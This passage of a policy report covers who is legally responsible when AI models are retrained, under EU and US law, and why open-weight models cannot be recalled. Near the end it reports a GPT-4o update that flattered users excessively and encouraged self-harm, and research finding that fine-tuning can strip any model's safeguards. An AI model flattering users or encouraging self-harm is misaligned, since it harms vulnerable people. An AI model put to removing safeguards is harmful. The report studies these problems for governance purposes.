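None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as grading, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

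Systems already in service when the rules start will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This could discourage a private landlord or clinic from retraining an old system to correct a bias, because the retraining might bring it under the rules.

### Who is responsible in the United States?

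The US has no general federal law that assigns duties to developers, retrainers and deployers of AI. Older laws on discrimination, medical products and privacy apply, and they mostly bind the institution that makes the decision. In its 2024 *Recommendations*, NTIA observed that the most effective way to reduce a risk is often to act at a later stage than the model's weights, and that several enforcement agencies considered AI to be covered by their existing powers over discrimination.

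**Healthcare.** Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied it to tools that support decisions about patients' care and gave these institutions until May 2025 to comply. They had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Clinical notes given to a model will usually include several of those traits. The hospital has these duties even if another company retrained the model.

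The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the makers of medical devices, including some software. A maker generally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining can be such a change. Since 2022, makers have been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan describing the changes they intend to make and how they will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can retrain within it without a new application. Some software that advises doctors is not legally a device, provided that doctors can check the basis for its advice themselves.

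**Education.** Schools that receive federal money may not discriminate by race, national origin, sex or disability, even when they use a grading model bought from a vendor. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals suing under Title VI, the main law on race and national origin discrimination in federally funded programs, must prove that the discrimination was intentional. A pattern like the one Gayed found in the scores of strong Japanese writers would not prove intent.

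**Criminal justice.** Title VI also covers police forces and courts that receive federal grants. In December 2025, the Department of Justice removed the ban on disparate impact (unjustified unequal effects) from its Title VI regulations. Defendants can still challenge how a court uses a score. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, but not as the deciding factor, and required written warnings about the scores' limitations.

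**Housing.** In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. The SafeRent case showed that renters can bring such claims against a screening company as well as a landlord. The housing department issued guidance on tenant screening on 2 May 2024 (National Low Income Housing Coalition [NLIHC], 2024). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) advised that ignoring the guidance's recommendations could count against a landlord or screening company in court.

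In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. An executive order cannot change the Fair Housing Act or overturn the 2015 ruling, so renters can still sue. But they have to pay for the case and find the evidence themselves, which is difficult when a company keeps its model and records private.

**Online platforms.** Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post and for removing posts in good faith, so users seldom have a claim when a retrained filter removes their harmless posts. But the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

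Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that covered decisions in education, healthcare and housing, among other areas. Under it, anyone who deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new, foreseeable risk of discrimination counted as a developer. A short retraining run could meet that definition, which suits equity work much better than the EU's computing threshold does. But legislators postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026 and kept debating its contents, so a deployer has to check which version is in force.

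### How does privacy law limit training on patients' and pupils' records?

In the US, the health privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital use patient records for its own operations, such as improving the quality of care, without each patient's permission. Using the records for research generally requires the patient's permission or a waiver from a review board. An outside company that handles the records for the hospital needs a contract that limits what it can do with them. HIPAA does not apply to records the hospital has properly stripped of identifying details.

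FERPA, the federal law on student records, generally requires consent before a school discloses identifiable records. A school can share them without consent with a contractor that does work its own staff would otherwise do, as long as the school keeps control of the records and the contractor uses them only for that work. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it trains an essay-grading model on one district's student essays and sells it to other districts. Families cannot sue under FERPA, so they depend on the Department of Education to enforce it.

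The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data used for fine-tuning and gives health data extra protection. The Digital Omnibus now lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, with safeguards and when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This may give a clinic a lawful way to compare error rates between ethnic groups if it had none before.

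### Should the law regulate retrainers directly?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that rules for the original developer can fail if anyone can later remove the safeguards. Direct duties on retrainers, such as testing the changed model and reporting incidents, would close that gap. But retrainers range from individuals to large corporations, and many lack the information about the base model needed for proper testing. A rule strict enough for a company that sells medical software could stop a housing charity from retraining at all.

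Lawmakers could instead require the original developer to limit the risks of retraining. Developers have more money and expertise, and there are far fewer of them to supervise. But they cannot foresee every use, and strict liability for what others do might lead them to stop publishing weights. Technical limits also offer little protection against a determined user. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful retraining difficult and expensive.

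Relying on existing law avoids new burdens for small organisations. Williams and colleagues consider clarifying liability for harm and issuing voluntary guidance, but warn that this may not be enough. Civil rights law, in particular, usually works only after someone has been harmed and has found out why. A rejected rental applicant seldom knows that a model was involved, and cannot show a pattern of discrimination without other applicants' results. The civil rights coalition that responded to NTIA wanted enforceable duties and opposed exempting open models from them.

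Williams and colleagues favour voluntary guidance now, duties on developers to reduce the risks of retraining, and direct rules for retrainers only where retrainers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Their main examples are weapons, cyberattacks and intimate images, so their conclusion does not necessarily apply to unfair grades or housing decisions. Those harms arise when an institution uses a model to make decisions about people, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems already impose duties at that point without regulating everyone who retrains a model.

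A company that publishes retrained weights for others to use may never reach the EU's computing threshold or build a high-risk system, so it could still have no provider duties. Requiring it to publish its test results, for example in a safety card, would cost much less than imposing full provider duties, and the school could check those results before using the model for grading.

### Why can't a developer recall an open model?

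In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could go back to the earlier version because the model ran on its own servers, and it did. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model downloaded over 3 million times a month. OpenAI could take down its own copy of that model but could not delete the copies on other people's computers.

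Retraining makes it harder to warn people about problems with a model. A school may have a model that was retrained more than once and renamed, with no record of the original. The original developer does not know whom to warn, and the school may not recognise its own model in a warning. Casper and colleagues note that these long supply chains also make it difficult to establish who is accountable for harm, and call for better ways to trace which model came from which.

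A product built on the weights can still be withdrawn. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a provider that finds its system does not comply must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it and inform deployers. A company that sells graders knows its customers and can do this. A hospital that built its own tool can switch it off if it learns of the flaw, so deployers should record exactly which base model they used and watch for problems that other users report.

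Because developers can't reliably recall a model, they have to find serious flaws before they publish the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, with limited access at first, so that a developer can observe unexpected uses and change the safeguards while it still controls every copy. The drawback for equity is that hospitals, schools and independent auditors would have to wait longer before they could retrain the model or inspect it in full.
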